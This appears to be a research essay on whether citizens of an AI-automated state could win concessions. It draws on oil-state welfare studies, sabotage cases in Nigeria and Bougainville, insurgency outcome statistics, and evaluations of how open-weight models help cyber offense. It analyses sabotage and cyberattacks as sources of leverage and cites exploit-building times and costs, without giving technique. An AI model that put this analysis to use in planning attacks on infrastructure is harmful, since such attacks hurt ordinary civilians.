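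Real countries fit each prediction. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) opens with Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then spent decades under a single autocrat. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea it fell from 263 to 109. (The paper labels the second pair of figures infant mortality, which normally covers only the first year of life. If the label is right, the gap between the countries is even wider.) In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small entourage controls the oil money, and the state barely exists outside the security services.

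Eibl and Hertog think the difference comes from fear. An oil ruler who feels safe will keep the money. If an organized movement with mass support tries to take over the state, the ruler has a reason to spend on welfare, because better schools and clinics may draw people away from the movement. Oil lets the ruler pay for both soldiers and clinics, while rulers without oil who face the same danger have to choose between them or tax the rich.

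They expect rulers to improve public services only when the rebels want power in the central government. Separatists want independence, and rulers can't easily buy off nationalism with services, so they usually treat separatism as a military problem. Brief protests are also unlikely to have much effect, because rulers can wait for them to end.

### Oman and the Dhofar rebellion

Oman discovered oil in the mid-1960s, when it had almost no infrastructure and most of its people couldn't read. Its ruler, Sultan Said, dreaded debt and refused to share the new income. His 1968 budget gave 75 percent of spending to defense, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education. He thought schools would encourage rebellion, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people".

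A rebellion began in Oman's southern region of Dhofar in 1965, mainly over poverty in a country that was growing rich. In 1968 the rebels became openly Marxist and set out to liberate all of Oman and its neighbors. By early 1970 they seemed to be winning in Dhofar, and a second group was organizing discontented young people across the rest of the country. When that group attacked the armed forces on the mainland, Sultan Said's son Qaboos and his British backers overthrew him.

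Within days of the coup in July 1970, Qaboos decided to provide schools, health facilities and water. Government spending rose from 20.6 million rials to 46 million by 1971, which was still only 92 percent of revenue. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of that year, and the number of schools from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Qaboos also kept spending heavily on the war. In 1975, defense and security took 45 percent of a budget more than six times as large as the 1973 budget.

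British diplomats reported as early as 1970 that some Dhofaris were returning to the Sultan's side and that the rebels were splitting. The diplomats had urged development for years, so they had some incentive to conclude that it was working. By 1976 the army had defeated the rebels in Dhofar, and the government had suppressed their allies elsewhere.

The rebellion frightened people close to Said who were able to remove him, though it never persuaded Said himself to concede anything. A threat can therefore work even on a ruler who would rather lose everything than give way, if someone close to him disagrees and has the means to act. A ruler who governed through machines would have fewer such people around him.

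Omanis got welfare, but Qaboos remained an absolute monarch until his death in 2020. Eibl and Hertog expect a ruler to prefer providing welfare to allowing elections or a parliament with real power, because oil money makes welfare cheap and the ruler keeps control of policy. They argue for this preference but don't test it, since their statistics measure health and schooling, not political rights.

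### The pattern in other countries

Oman could be a special case, because British advisers had great influence there and a quarrel within the royal family may have affected what Qaboos did. Eibl and Hertog therefore looked for the same pattern worldwide, using data that begin in 1950 for most purposes. They used ratings from Varieties of Democracy, a research project that scores countries' political conditions. They counted a country as threatened from the first year its "anti-system movements" scored at least 3 out of 4, which means the movements posed a substantial threat to the regime. They called a country oil-rich if it consistently received at least $500 per person in oil income.

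Their main method, generalized synthetic control, estimates what would have happened in each threatened country without the threat. It finds trends shared by countries that faced no such movement, measures how closely the threatened country followed each trend before the threat, and projects that relationship forward. The estimated effect is the gap between the projection and the actual outcome.

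The table gives the average effect over the 15 years after a threat began, with the number of threatened countries in parentheses. The two equality measures run from 0 to 4, and a higher score means fewer people lack decent basic schooling or health care. Effects on enrollment are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Oil-rich, rebels seek central power | Oil-rich, separatists | Oil-poor, rebels seek central power | Oil-poor, separatists |
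|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health equality | +0.25 (14) | +0.06 (5) | −0.01 (16) | +0.05 (7) |
| Education equality | +0.22 (16) | +0.36 (5) | −0.09 (16) | −0.12 (7) |
| Primary enrollment | +9.7 (7) | −8.9 (3) | −5.9 (8) | +11.5 (4) |
| Secondary enrollment | +15.0 (9) | +0.4 (4) | −0.5 (13) | −5.5 (6) |

Only oil-rich countries whose rebels wanted central power improved on all four measures. Their secondary enrollment was 15 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, which is a large effect but is based on nine countries. Separatist movements in oil-rich countries were associated with better education equality and lower primary enrollment, and had no clear effect on the other two measures. Each of those results is based on three to five countries, so they show little more than the lack of a consistent benefit.

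Eibl and Hertog then used a difference-in-difference design, which compares changes in outcomes in threatened countries with changes elsewhere, and let the effect vary with oil income. Outcomes again improved more after threats from movements seeking central power than after separatist threats, except that primary enrollment showed no clear pattern. Secondary enrollment differed little between the two kinds of threat. At an oil income of $8,000 per person, the published coefficients imply that it rises about 8 points after a center-seeking threat and about 9 after a separatist one. The evidence that only center-seeking movements win welfare is therefore stronger for health than for schooling.

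The effect of threats on welfare in oil states appeared for leftist movements, which were the most common kind and usually demanded redistribution, but not for religious or far-right ones, though there were few of those. Physical repression rose after every kind of threat, in countries with and without oil, so welfare accompanied repression instead of replacing it. Bad public services may also cause rebellions. Eibl and Hertog reply that, before the threats, the threatened countries had followed the same trends as the countries they were compared with, and that a history of bad services should make an improvement harder to detect. They did not test whether oil rulers who face no threat provide less welfare than rulers without oil, as the idea of an oil curse would predict.

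For citizens with open AI models, the kind of movement studied matters more than the size of the effect. The movements in this study had mass support and a permanent organization that could recruit and learn. Scattered individuals who could each do serious damage would have neither. Only a ruler who believed that public sympathy kept them going would try to weaken them with welfare.

### Protest, violence and organization

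Studies of oil states disagree about whether an organized movement should use violence. Mazaheri (2017), in *Oil, Dissent, and Distribution*, found that oil-rich countries with demonstrations or riots provided better water and sanitation than those without them. Countries with nonviolent mass movements also did better than those with violent ones. Eibl and Hertog summarize his year-by-year results more strongly, saying that oil improved welfare where protest was nonviolent and worsened it where protest was violent.

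Ishak (2019), in *Autocratic Survival Strategies*, found almost the opposite in 88 authoritarian countries between 1981 and 2006. Rulers responded to mass violence with both more spending and more repression, but generally responded to civil protest with repression alone. A one-standard-deviation increase in violence raised government spending by about 2 percent in the short run and roughly 12 percent in the long run. Higher oil income per person was associated with higher spending when threats were low or moderate, but not when they were severe. Oil income didn't make rulers less repressive.

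The spending result is weaker evidence of concessions than it seems. Ishak measured the government's total current consumption, which includes the everyday costs of the army and police, so some of the extra money may have gone to fighting the people behind the violence. Violence also had no significant effect on spending in the simpler models, only in those that allowed spending and repression to influence each other.

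Some of the disagreement probably comes from timing. Fighting closes schools and damages water systems, so services can get worse in the year of a revolt even if the ruler has decided to improve them. Eibl and Hertog found that the benefits usually became clear only a few years after the threat began, and they think this makes their results compatible with Mazaheri's. The movements they studied also weren't necessarily violent, and civil wars occurred in only 14 percent of the country-years in which such a movement was active.

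Peaceful movements may have another advantage in oil states, since a study summarized by Peace Science Digest found that oil generally blocks a shift to democracy only when the revolt is violent. But such movements may also be rarer there. *Curving the resource curse* reports in its subtitle that oil and gas revenue makes nonviolent campaigns less likely to start. If both findings are right, citizens of oil states are less likely to use the method with the better chance of bringing democracy.

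None of these studies separates sabotage from threats to a ruler's hold on power, which rulers have more reason to fear.

### The Niger Delta and Bougainville

Two well-known cases come closer, because sabotage stopped a large part of the state's income. In both, the people involved lived beside a resource that the government needed far more than it needed them.

Oil earns most of Nigeria's export income, but people in the Niger Delta, where it is produced, received little of the money and lived with heavy pollution. From 2006 an armed movement there attacked oil installations and kidnapped workers, and output fell sharply. In 2009 President Umaru Yar'Adua offered an amnesty. Fighters who handed in their weapons received a pardon, a monthly stipend and the promise of job training. The attacks died down and production recovered.

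Sabotage therefore won money from a government that did not need the saboteurs' labor. Most of the money went to men who had fought. Tens of thousands of them enrolled in the amnesty, out of a regional population of tens of millions, and some former commanders later got lucrative contracts to guard pipelines. The amnesty did not give the region the larger share of oil revenue that its activists had demanded, and people who had never taken up arms still lived with oil spills.

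The peace also depended on continued payment. After a new president, Muhammadu Buhari, cut the program's budget, a group called the Niger Delta Avengers began attacking oil facilities in 2016, and output fell again. The government then restored much of the funding. Shavell and Spier's model of repeated threats would predict roughly this pattern.

Nigeria's amnesty might have worked better if it had paid more people. Cordella and Onder (2016), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, conclude that transferring a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while transferring a small share can trigger it. They also find that paying people directly prevents conflict more effectively than paying local governments. The amnesty paid people directly, but it chose them because they had fought, which gave other young men a reason to fight.

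The result was much worse in Bougainville, an island in Papua New Guinea whose Panguna copper mine supplied a large part of the country's exports and an important part of government revenue. Local landowners objected to the environmental damage and their small share of the profits, and sabotage forced the mine to close in 1989. The government sent troops and later blockaded the island. The dispute grew into a war for independence that lasted about a decade and killed thousands of people, many of them because the blockade kept out medicine.

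When the rebels closed the mine, which stayed shut for decades, they gave up most of their power to bargain over it, because they could no longer threaten to stop production. The islanders also suffered far more from the blockade than the government did from the lost revenue. A peace agreement in 2001 gave Bougainville autonomy and a referendum, a larger political concession than Oman's rebels won. Almost everyone voted for independence when the referendum was held in 2019. But the agreement followed a long war that the army had failed to win, so little of the concession can be attributed to the sabotage.

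Both movements were regional, and neither led to nationwide welfare like Oman's. They are also famous because the sabotage did so much damage. Attempts that failed early or were prevented by police leave less of a record, so these two cases probably make sabotage look more powerful than it usually is.

### Three objections to relying on revolt

Drago and Laine see two main ways out of the resource curse. A country with good institutions can spend its resource revenue on the public, as Norway does, which was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil. Or a country can develop other industries, so that the state needs its people's work again. Drago and Laine accept Eibl and Hertog's finding that credible threats of revolt have pushed autocrats into building welfare states, but they give three reasons not to count on this once AI can do people's jobs.

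They argue that a revolt doesn't break the curse, because the state still has an incentive to neglect its people. This is right, and Eibl and Hertog's own theory implies it. The rulers in that theory spend on clinics to survive and would otherwise keep the money. For the people using the clinics, though, the ruler's motive matters less than how long the spending lasts. Citizens would still depend on a threat, but the threat could still win them something.

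Drago and Laine also expect such concessions to be unstable, since a ruler who has calmed the people can return to repression. Oman is evidence against this. Its leftist movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, yet the government was still providing generous public services when Eibl and Hertog wrote, more than forty years later. They think welfare lasts because cutting it would give opponents something to rally around. That risk wouldn't deter a ruler with enough control to stop opponents from rallying at all.

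Their statistics can't show how long welfare would last without any threat, because they count a country as threatened in every year after the first serious threat, even if the movement has collapsed. They therefore never compare the dangerous years with the safe ones that follow. Oil rulers also have a reason to educate their people besides the risk of revolt, since the oil will run out and the country will need another source of income. Drago and Laine point out that AI won't run out. In the Niger Delta, the government cut the payments once the region was quiet, then restored them in response to attacks. The evidence on stability is mixed, and Oman's record is better than Drago and Laine's objection suggests.

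Their last objection is that AI would let a state spot nearly every serious threat, while cheap autonomous drones could make an armed uprising hopeless. We can't learn from past oil states whether that is true. In Oman, Qaboos and the British acted because they thought the regime might fall. Eibl and Hertog argue that repression is risky for a ruler because the security forces may defect and the conflict may escalate until the ruler loses power. If machines removed both dangers, the ruler could still afford welfare but would have no need to provide it. This is the most serious of the three objections, because rulers made the concessions out of fear of losing power.

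Drago and Laine conclude that autocracies with labor-replacing AI will succumb to the curse, and that democracy is probably necessary to escape it. They cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that fairly democratic countries avoided the damage. That fits the advice from bargaining theory to secure political rights while citizens are still strong, instead of relying on payments later.

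### The people oil states still need

An automated state could have even more money than an oil state, so its ruler could more easily afford welfare. Eibl and Hertog didn't find their effect when they replaced oil income with mineral income or foreign aid, which were much smaller, so the amount of income may matter. But a ruler who can afford welfare doesn't have to provide it, as Equatorial Guinea shows.

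The comparison is weakest where oil states still depend on people to extract the oil. A small workforce that produces most of a country's income can have enormous leverage. In late 1978, striking oil workers cut off most of Iran's oil exports, and the Shah's government fell a few months later. Drago and Laine acknowledge that oil states need some workers but expect better robots to reduce that need.

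Oil rulers have also needed soldiers. Qaboos could buy weapons with oil money, but he still needed men to fight in Dhofar. Soldiers are less likely to turn on a government that has just built a school in their village, which gives rulers another reason to provide welfare. A ruler with automated forces would lose this reason for treating people well.

Many oil states have also relied on foreign protectors. Britain wanted a stable Oman, pressed for development and helped to remove Sultan Said, who refused it. Iran gave Oman military support from late 1972. Eibl and Hertog doubt that this support made much difference to welfare, because Qaboos had already made the main decisions. Their tentative results suggest that the general pattern also holds for regimes without foreign support. Still, Said's overthrow depended on an outside power that could act against him and thought his neglect of his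 people was dangerous. A state that could defend itself with its own machines might have no foreign protector to put such pressure on its ruler.

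## How insurgents have fared against stronger states

Oil rulers made concessions mainly because they feared losing power to an organized revolt. How much a ruler should fear one depends on how often armed movements have beaten stronger governments or forced them to compromise. Political scientists have counted the results of several hundred such wars since 1800. The weaker side has won more often than you would expect from its weapons, especially since the First World War. But most of the reasons have little to do with weapons, and several wouldn't help citizens fighting their own automated state.

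### Three counts of wins and losses

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) studied wars in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other. He measured power by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces, and he halved the stronger side's figure before comparing the two because great powers have commitments elsewhere. By this measure, the United States and its allies were about 53 times as powerful as North Vietnam.

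In *Rage against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson (2009) studied only insurgencies, which they define as long violent struggles by non-state groups against the existing authority. They included a war if it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, with at least 100 casualties on each side, and the insurgents fought as guerrillas, operating in small mobile groups, avoiding pitched battles and trying to win civilian support.

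In *How Insurgencies End*, Connable and Libicki (2010) examined 89 insurgencies for RAND, an American research organization that does much of its work for the military. They began with an existing list of 127, dropped 51 that looked more like coups or brief insurrections, and added 13.

| Study | Period | Wars | Unclear outcomes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arreguín-Toft | 1800–1998 | Just under 200 | Stalemates and unfinished wars count as losses for the stronger side | Weaker side won nearly 30% |
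| Lyall and Wilson | 1800–2005 | 286 | Draws are separate from state wins | Great powers won 81% before World War I and 40% after; other states won 80% and 33% |
| Connable and Libicki | 1934–2006 | 89 | Mixed outcomes are separate | Governments won 28, insurgents won 26, 19 were mixed, 16 were unfinished |

The results for recent wars are closer than they seem. In Connable and Libicki's data, governments won 52 percent of the wars that had a clear winner. Counting mixed outcomes as failures to win lowers the figure to 38 percent, which is between Lyall and Wilson's two figures for the period after the First World War. So modern governments have won outright a little over a third of the time, and insurgents have won about as often.

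The record has changed little since Connable and Libicki's count. Of the wars they listed as unfinished, Sri Lanka's ended in 2009 when the government destroyed the Tamil Tigers, Colombia's main rebel army signed a peace agreement in 2016, and the Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021.

### Which wars the counts include

All three counts leave out movements that the state stopped early. Connable and Libicki warn that this may skew their results, since a group must already have some strength to fight a war that kills a thousand people. Lyall and Wilson think their list is surely missing nineteenth-century insurgencies, particularly ones in which the state wiped out the insurgents and their whole society. A citizen deciding whether to join a revolt would want to know the success rate for all revolts, including those stopped early, and that rate must be lower than any in the table.

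In Connable and Libicki's data, insurgents who fought for independence from a colonial power, or for black majority rule in southern Africa, almost always won once their campaign was under way. The Mau Mau rebellion in Kenya was the notable exception. Insurgents who wanted to break away from an existing country, or to govern part of it themselves, failed more often than they succeeded. Governments in sub-Saharan Africa lost 13 of 22 finished wars, but only 7 of 15 when Connable and Libicki exclude the struggles against colonial and white minority rule.

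Some analysts exclude these wars before looking for what makes a government win, on the grounds that historical trends were already against the losing side. Doing so reduced one count from 71 wars to 59. Excluding them makes sense here too, because an automated state fighting its own citizens would not be a colonial power at the end of an imperial age.

The counts also exclude most quick uprisings in a capital city, which can bring down a government in days. These uprisings usually succeed because soldiers refuse to fire, so excluding them probably doesn't make a revolt against machines look much less likely to succeed than it is.

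### Whether machines made armies worse at this

Since the First World War, armies have acquired tanks, aircraft and helicopters, and have become much less successful against guerrillas. Lyall and Wilson think mechanization caused the decline. Armies used to buy, requisition or loot food where they fought, so soldiers had to deal constantly with local people. They were often brutal, but they learned who held power in a village, who resented whom, and who might change sides. A mechanized army brings its fuel and spare parts from home, lives on large bases and has fewer soldiers to send out on foot. It therefore knows less about the population and can't easily tell insurgents from everyone else. When it punishes people who aren't insurgents, staying out of the insurgency no longer keeps anyone safe, and joining starts to look safer.

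Lyall and Wilson tested this by counting soldiers per armored vehicle in each state's army the year before the war. After 1917, states with armies in the most mechanized quarter had about half the estimated chance of victory of those in the least mechanized quarter, holding constant factors such as outside support, terrain and type of government. More mechanized armies also did worse than less mechanized ones in the same decade, so the result doesn't come only from mechanization rising over time as state victories became rarer. Some of the margins of error include reductions of more than 100 percent, which are impossible for a probability, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

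They also found that states that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars after 1945, while states that used 25 or fewer won 41 of 103. This is weaker evidence, because governments may send helicopters to the wars that are already hardest to win.

Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004 to see whether information was the reason. The 101st Air Assault Division had about 68 soldiers per vehicle and sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot. The 4th Infantry Division had 10 soldiers per vehicle. It belonged to a larger force of 35,000 that averaged 169 patrols a day, and most of the division's own patrols stayed in their vehicles. The 101st learned more about the people around it and did better. But the 4th had to control Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's birthplace. Lyall and Wilson call the comparison suggestive, and much of the evidence comes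 from a survey of 25 soldiers and marines and from one author's service in Iraq.

Arreguín-Toft instead attributes the decline to strong states choosing the wrong strategy. In his account, a stronger army wins quickly if the weaker side meets it in open battle. If the weaker side turns to guerrilla war while the stronger one keeps looking for an army to destroy, the war drags on and the stronger side gives up. Strong sides won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides took the same approach, direct or indirect, but weak sides won 63 percent of those in which they took opposite approaches. Wars with opposite approaches lasted almost five years on average, compared with less than three for the others.

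Lyall and Wilson object that he mixed guerrilla wars with conventional ones, and that his main test didn't account for differences in terrain, type of government or the balance of power. They also point out that strategies change during a war and are hard to classify, whereas researchers can count an army's vehicles before the war starts. The two explanations overlap, because an army built around tanks is likely to seek battles.

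Neither study fully separates its proposed cause from others that emerged at about the same time, such as nationalism and the Cold War. Lyall and Wilson note that Afghanistan, Angola, Algeria and Yemen had some of the most mechanized armies. A government may buy tanks instead of recruiting more infantry because it distrusts its own people, and that distrust could itself help explain why it loses.

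Which explanation is right matters a lot for citizens of an automated state. If machines themselves were the problem, an army of robots should be the worst of all at fighting insurgents. But if the problem was that soldiers in vehicles didn't learn enough, AI might solve it.

### What the state needs to know

Eli Berman, Jacob Shapiro and Joseph Felter argue that wars against insurgents are contests for information. In their model, civilians usually know who the insurgents are and decide whether to tell the government. The government can encourage them to talk by providing services, and the insurgents can threaten anyone who does. Connable and Libicki's case studies support part of this model. Where civilians were willing to report on insurgents, the government's efforts to secure the area were usually going well.

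This gives people some leverage even if the ruler has no use for their labor. They can refuse to say what they know, and the ruler may have to treat them decently to change their minds. This leverage may also help explain why oil states have spent money on clinics in places where they were fighting rebels.

An automated state would need such help less if it could learn from cameras, phone records and AI analysis what it used to learn from neighbors. Lyall and Wilson concluded from Iraq that no technological shortcut could replace talking to people. But in the war they studied, fought in 2003, somebody still had to read the reports and listen to the recordings. Borretti predicts an intelligence analyst for every citizen, which would remove this limit.

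Surveillance might not give a state everything it used to get from informants, since people who expect to be watched can meet in person or say less. But if the state learned enough from surveillance to act without people's cooperation, it would no longer have that reason to earn it.

### Foreign occupiers can leave

Many famous victories over stronger armies were won against foreigners. Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that great powers lose small wars because they care less about the result. Only the weaker side is fighting for survival, so after enough delays and setbacks the stronger side's public, or rivals within its elite, will force it to withdraw. By his account, this is why the United States lost in Vietnam even though its army was never in danger of destruction.

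Arreguín-Toft thinks Mack is right about how such wars end but wrong that power determines how much each side cares. Great powers have often persuaded themselves that a distant war was vital. Britain, for example, fought the Boers because it believed that the route to India, and therefore the empire, depended on controlling southern Africa. Mack's theory also doesn't explain why great powers lost more of these wars after 1950 than before.

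Some statistical evidence suggests that being foreign is a disadvantage. Lyall and Wilson estimated that after 1917, occupiers were 59 percent less likely to win than governments fighting at home. They found no such disadvantage before then, and the later one was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for countries with unusually good or bad records.

A government fighting insurgents at home can't withdraw, as a foreign army can when it tires of a war. Its leaders stand to lose their property, their freedom and perhaps their lives, so they have as much reason to keep fighting as the insurgents do. This may be why Connable and Libicki found, contrary to Arreguín-Toft, that the longer an insurgency lasted, the more likely the government was to win, though the relationship was weak.

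Gil Merom argued in a 2003 book that democracies lose small wars because educated middle-class voters won't accept the casualties and brutality that winning requires. The evidence for this is mixed. In Lyall and Wilson's data, states with more democratic institutions did worse after 1945, but stable democracies did not do significantly worse than other states. In a study of almost 200 insurgencies since 1804, Yuri Zhukov found that democracies were more likely to succeed, though how much the type of government mattered depended on how strictly he defined success.

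Even if Merom is right, voters would restrain an automated state only if it still held elections that could remove its leaders. Machines would also replace the soldiers whose deaths helped turn voters against earlier wars.

Insurgents do sometimes overthrow their own governments. The Chinese Nationalists lost in 1949, Fulgencio Batista fled Cuba at the start of 1959, and Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria collapsed in less than two weeks in late 2024, after seeming for years to be winning. In each case, the army stopped fighting for the government. Connable and Libicki treat rising desertion and defection as one of the best signs that a war is turning. A ruler with automated forces would have far fewer people who could desert.

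An automated state might behave like an occupier in one way. If it had no use for a region's people and nothing valuable was there, it might not consider the region worth fighting over. Insurgents could then win self-rule fairly easily. But people who live on payments from an automated economy need a share of what it produces, and a ruler might be willing to let them go without one.

### Arms, money and refuge from other states

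Help from abroad is one of the factors most clearly associated with insurgent success. Among Connable and Libicki's decided cases, insurgents with a state sponsor won twice as often as they lost, but those whose sponsor withdrew completely lost four times as often as they won. Lyall and Wilson scored insurgents on whether they received aid and whether they could take refuge in a neighboring country. Higher scores were associated with worse results for the state, both before and after the First World War.

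Sponsors may prefer to back insurgents who already look likely to win, which would exaggerate how much sponsorship appears to help. But that is a weaker explanation for insurgents' collapse after a sponsor leaves, which Connable and Libicki call one of their most robust findings. Greek communists, for example, lost their sponsors in the late 1940s and were then defeated. Refuge abroad helped only if the host country offered it willingly. Consistent support also mattered more than the number of sponsors. In Angola, the rebel group UNITA received help from more than a dozen countries but could rely on none of them, and it lost to the MPLA, whose support was consistent.

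This cause could survive automation better than the others. A foreign government could give citizens things that a downloaded model doesn't, such as newer models, computing power to run them and a safe place for their leaders to live. This help could keep the citizens' threat from becoming obsolete as the ruler's defenses improved. A sponsor that disliked the ruler wouldn't need to care whether the citizens could work.

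The sponsor would then hold most of the leverage. It could trade the citizens' cause for something it wanted more, and the ruler would probably rather make a deal with one government than with thousands of anonymous opponents. The sponsor might also be afraid to help, because a state that could supply a rival's citizens with serious means of disruption would have to worry about the rival doing the same to it.

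### How much the rifle explains

Since 1800, insurgents have done worse when the main weapons were cheap and better when they were expensive, roughly the opposite of what Orwell's rule implies. States did best against insurgents between 1850 and 1875, before tanks and aircraft existed. They did much worse after 1918, when they had weapons no guerrilla could build or afford. The Boers, one of Orwell's examples, lost the war of 1899 to 1902, and Lyall and Wilson list it as a victory for the state.

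This isn't a fair test of everything Orwell said, because many people who fought colonial armies in the nineteenth century had few modern rifles, and the revolutions he had in mind came before 1800. Arreguín-Toft also mentions an explanation closer to Orwell's, that modern small arms spread to poorer countries after 1945 and made them too hard to occupy. Cheap automatic rifles probably did help, but rebels who lost had them too, so rifles can't explain much of why some rebels won and others lost.

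Researchers still disagree about how much military strength matters in general. Connable and Libicki found that insurgents don't need to be militarily strong to win, and that strength can backfire by frightening the government into a greater effort, as happened in Colombia and Sri Lanka. Aronson, Huth, Lichbach and Chang (2015) argue in a working paper that researchers now discount military strength too much, and that what rebels can do on the battlefield helps determine whether they win, get a good settlement or disappear. Even on that view, a rebel group's capability depends on its ability to recruit, supply and direct people, which a weapon doesn't provide.

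Connable and Libicki found that unified hierarchies did better than loose networks, and that insurgencies rarely succeeded in urbanized countries with middle or high incomes. People who have only a downloaded model in common would resemble the insurgents who usually lost, because they would be an extremely loose network and an automated state is likely to be rich and urban.

### Whether attacks on civilians win concessions

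Disrupting an automated economy would hurt ordinary people as well as the ruler, so how insurgents who attacked civilians have fared is relevant even if the disrupters don't intend to kill anyone. Connable and Libicki found that insurgents who used terror broadly tended to lose, while those whose attacks largely spared civilians were more likely to win. They suggest that indiscriminate terror is often a sign of weakness or overconfidence, so some of these groups may already have been losing.

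Max Abrahms reached a similar conclusion in 2006. He compared the stated aims of groups that the United States had designated as foreign terrorist organizations with what they achieved, and found that they rarely got what they wanted. Groups that mainly attacked civilians did especially badly. He argues that people judge a group's aims by the effects of its attacks. If a group kills civilians, people conclude that it wants to destroy their society, whatever its stated aims, and they see no point in making concessions, which is another case of the assurance problem.

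Jakana Thomas's 2014 study of African civil wars seems to contradict this. She found that governments were more likely to negotiate with rebels who carried out more terrorist attacks, and offered them more concessions.

Both findings can be right, because a government can make concessions without giving a group what it is fighting for. It might agree to talks, release prisoners or offer a few rebel leaders positions, and still keep control of the country. Thomas would count such concessions as a gain for the rebels, but Abrahms would say the group had failed if it aimed to take power or create a new state.

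Thomas and Abrahms also studied different kinds of conflict. Thomas's rebels were already fighting civil wars, often against weak governments that couldn't protect their people. Each attack made that weakness more obvious, and the rebels usually had leaders the government could negotiate with. Many of the groups Abrahms studied were smaller, wanted more than any government would give, or faced states strong enough to wait them out. It is also hard to tell whether attacks lead to talks, since a government may offer talks because it is losing the war, at a time when attacks happen to be increasing.

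A highly automated state would be closer to Abrahms's strong governments than to the weak ones in Thomas's study. People who lost food or heat because of an attack would have good reason to think the attackers didn't care about them. A few attackers might still get a private deal, as the fighters in the Niger Delta did, but they would struggle to persuade the public that they were acting on its behalf.

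### What insurgents won, and what it cost

Insurgents can win very different things. Some overthrow the government, as in China and Cuba. Some gain local autonomy, so their region runs more of its own affairs while the government survives. Others get a better deal within the existing state. In Colombia, the M-19 guerrillas gave up their weapons and became a political party. In Djibouti, the rebel group FRUD demobilized in exchange for cabinet posts for two of its leaders.

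Disruption gives citizens leverage if it wins them a better bargain, even without a rebel victory, so rebel victories are not quite the right measure. Lyall and Wilson treat both of these settlements as draws, and in Connable and Libicki's data 19 of the 73 finished wars, or 26 percent, had mixed outcomes. Not all of those outcomes helped the public, since two cabinet posts, for example, may do very little for anyone except the people who get them.

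Counting draws can also miss concessions. Lyall and Wilson record a win for the state whenever it destroys the insurgents' organization, even if it raised living standards to do so. Oman's defeat of the Dhofar rebels would be a state victory by this definition, although Omanis gained schools and hospitals from it. Connable and Libicki suggest that the people whom insurgents represent could be said to win every clearly decided case, because a lasting victory usually requires the government to deal with the grievances behind the revolt.

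A government can deal with a grievance by frightening people out of expressing it. Lyall and Wilson count Argentina's defeat of the ERP, a guerrilla group, in the 1970s as a state victory. The military government that completed the defeat also abducted and killed thousands of Argentines, many of whom had never fought anyone.

Civilians often suffer more from an insurgency than the fighters on either side. Arreguín-Toft reports that as many as 28,000 Boer women and children died in British concentration camps during the war in South Africa, more than all the combatants killed or wounded on both sides. In Guatemala, where rebels fought the state from 1960 to 1996, a UN-backed truth commission estimated that about 200,000 people were killed or disappeared. Most of the identified victims were Mayan, and the commission held the state responsible for the great majority of the abuses. The median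 insurgency in Connable and Libicki's data lasted ten years, so even people who eventually got a better government might have waited many years for it.

Arreguín-Toft argues that this kind of brutality can work. Guerrillas need somewhere to hide and people who give them food and information, and a state willing to destroy both can defeat them. His example is the Murid War (1830–1859), in which Russia defeated Muslim tribes in the Caucasus Mountains after its army cut down much of the forest that sheltered them. Guerrilla war leaves the fighters' homes and families within the enemy's reach, so it depends on the enemy not attacking them.

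States fighting insurgents have held back from massacres partly because of public opinion at home and the risk that other countries would intervene. Many also wanted the population to work and pay taxes afterwards. An automated state would not have that reason for restraint. If its ruler also no longer answered to voters, foreign governments might be the only ones left who could deter a massacre.

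## Whether open models favor attackers or defenders in cyberspace

Most insurgents who beat stronger states needed recruits, somewhere to hide and help from abroad. Breaking into a computer network takes much less, and one person with a capable open-weight model might do it from home. An automated economy would also depend on its computers even more than today's does. If citizens whose labor nobody needs can still threaten serious disruption, they would probably do it through cyberattacks.

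The state can use the same kind of model as its attackers to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems. Open models therefore give citizens leverage only if attackers get more out of AI than defenders do.

### What a downloaded model supplies

Few people can take a program apart, find a flaw in it and write an exploit (code that uses the flaw to break in). A capable model can do much of this for someone who can't. Anthropic reports that a shortage of experts used to slow the work of turning known flaws into exploits, and that the best models have largely removed this limit. It has also tested GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026), the model turned two publicly known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.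 A novice might have needed longer, or failed. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has some interest in making open ones look dangerous.

Open models also make it cheap to retry an attack. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares the price of one long attempt at a simulated attack. An attempt costs about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro, from China's DeepSeek. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with either closed model. V4-Pro is weaker, though, and retrying doesn't help if a task is beyond its abilities.

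An open model doesn't give its users access to a target. AISI's simulated attacks begin after the attacker has reached the network, but a real attacker has to get that far and then avoid being noticed. Users also need the chips to run the model and the organization that bargaining requires.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into an index of general ability. In May 2026, it found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months since January (*Open-weight models*). The lag has usually been longer on cyber tasks.

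| Published | Measured by | What was compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for V4-Pro |
| July 2026 | AISI | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2, more for V4-Pro |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 |

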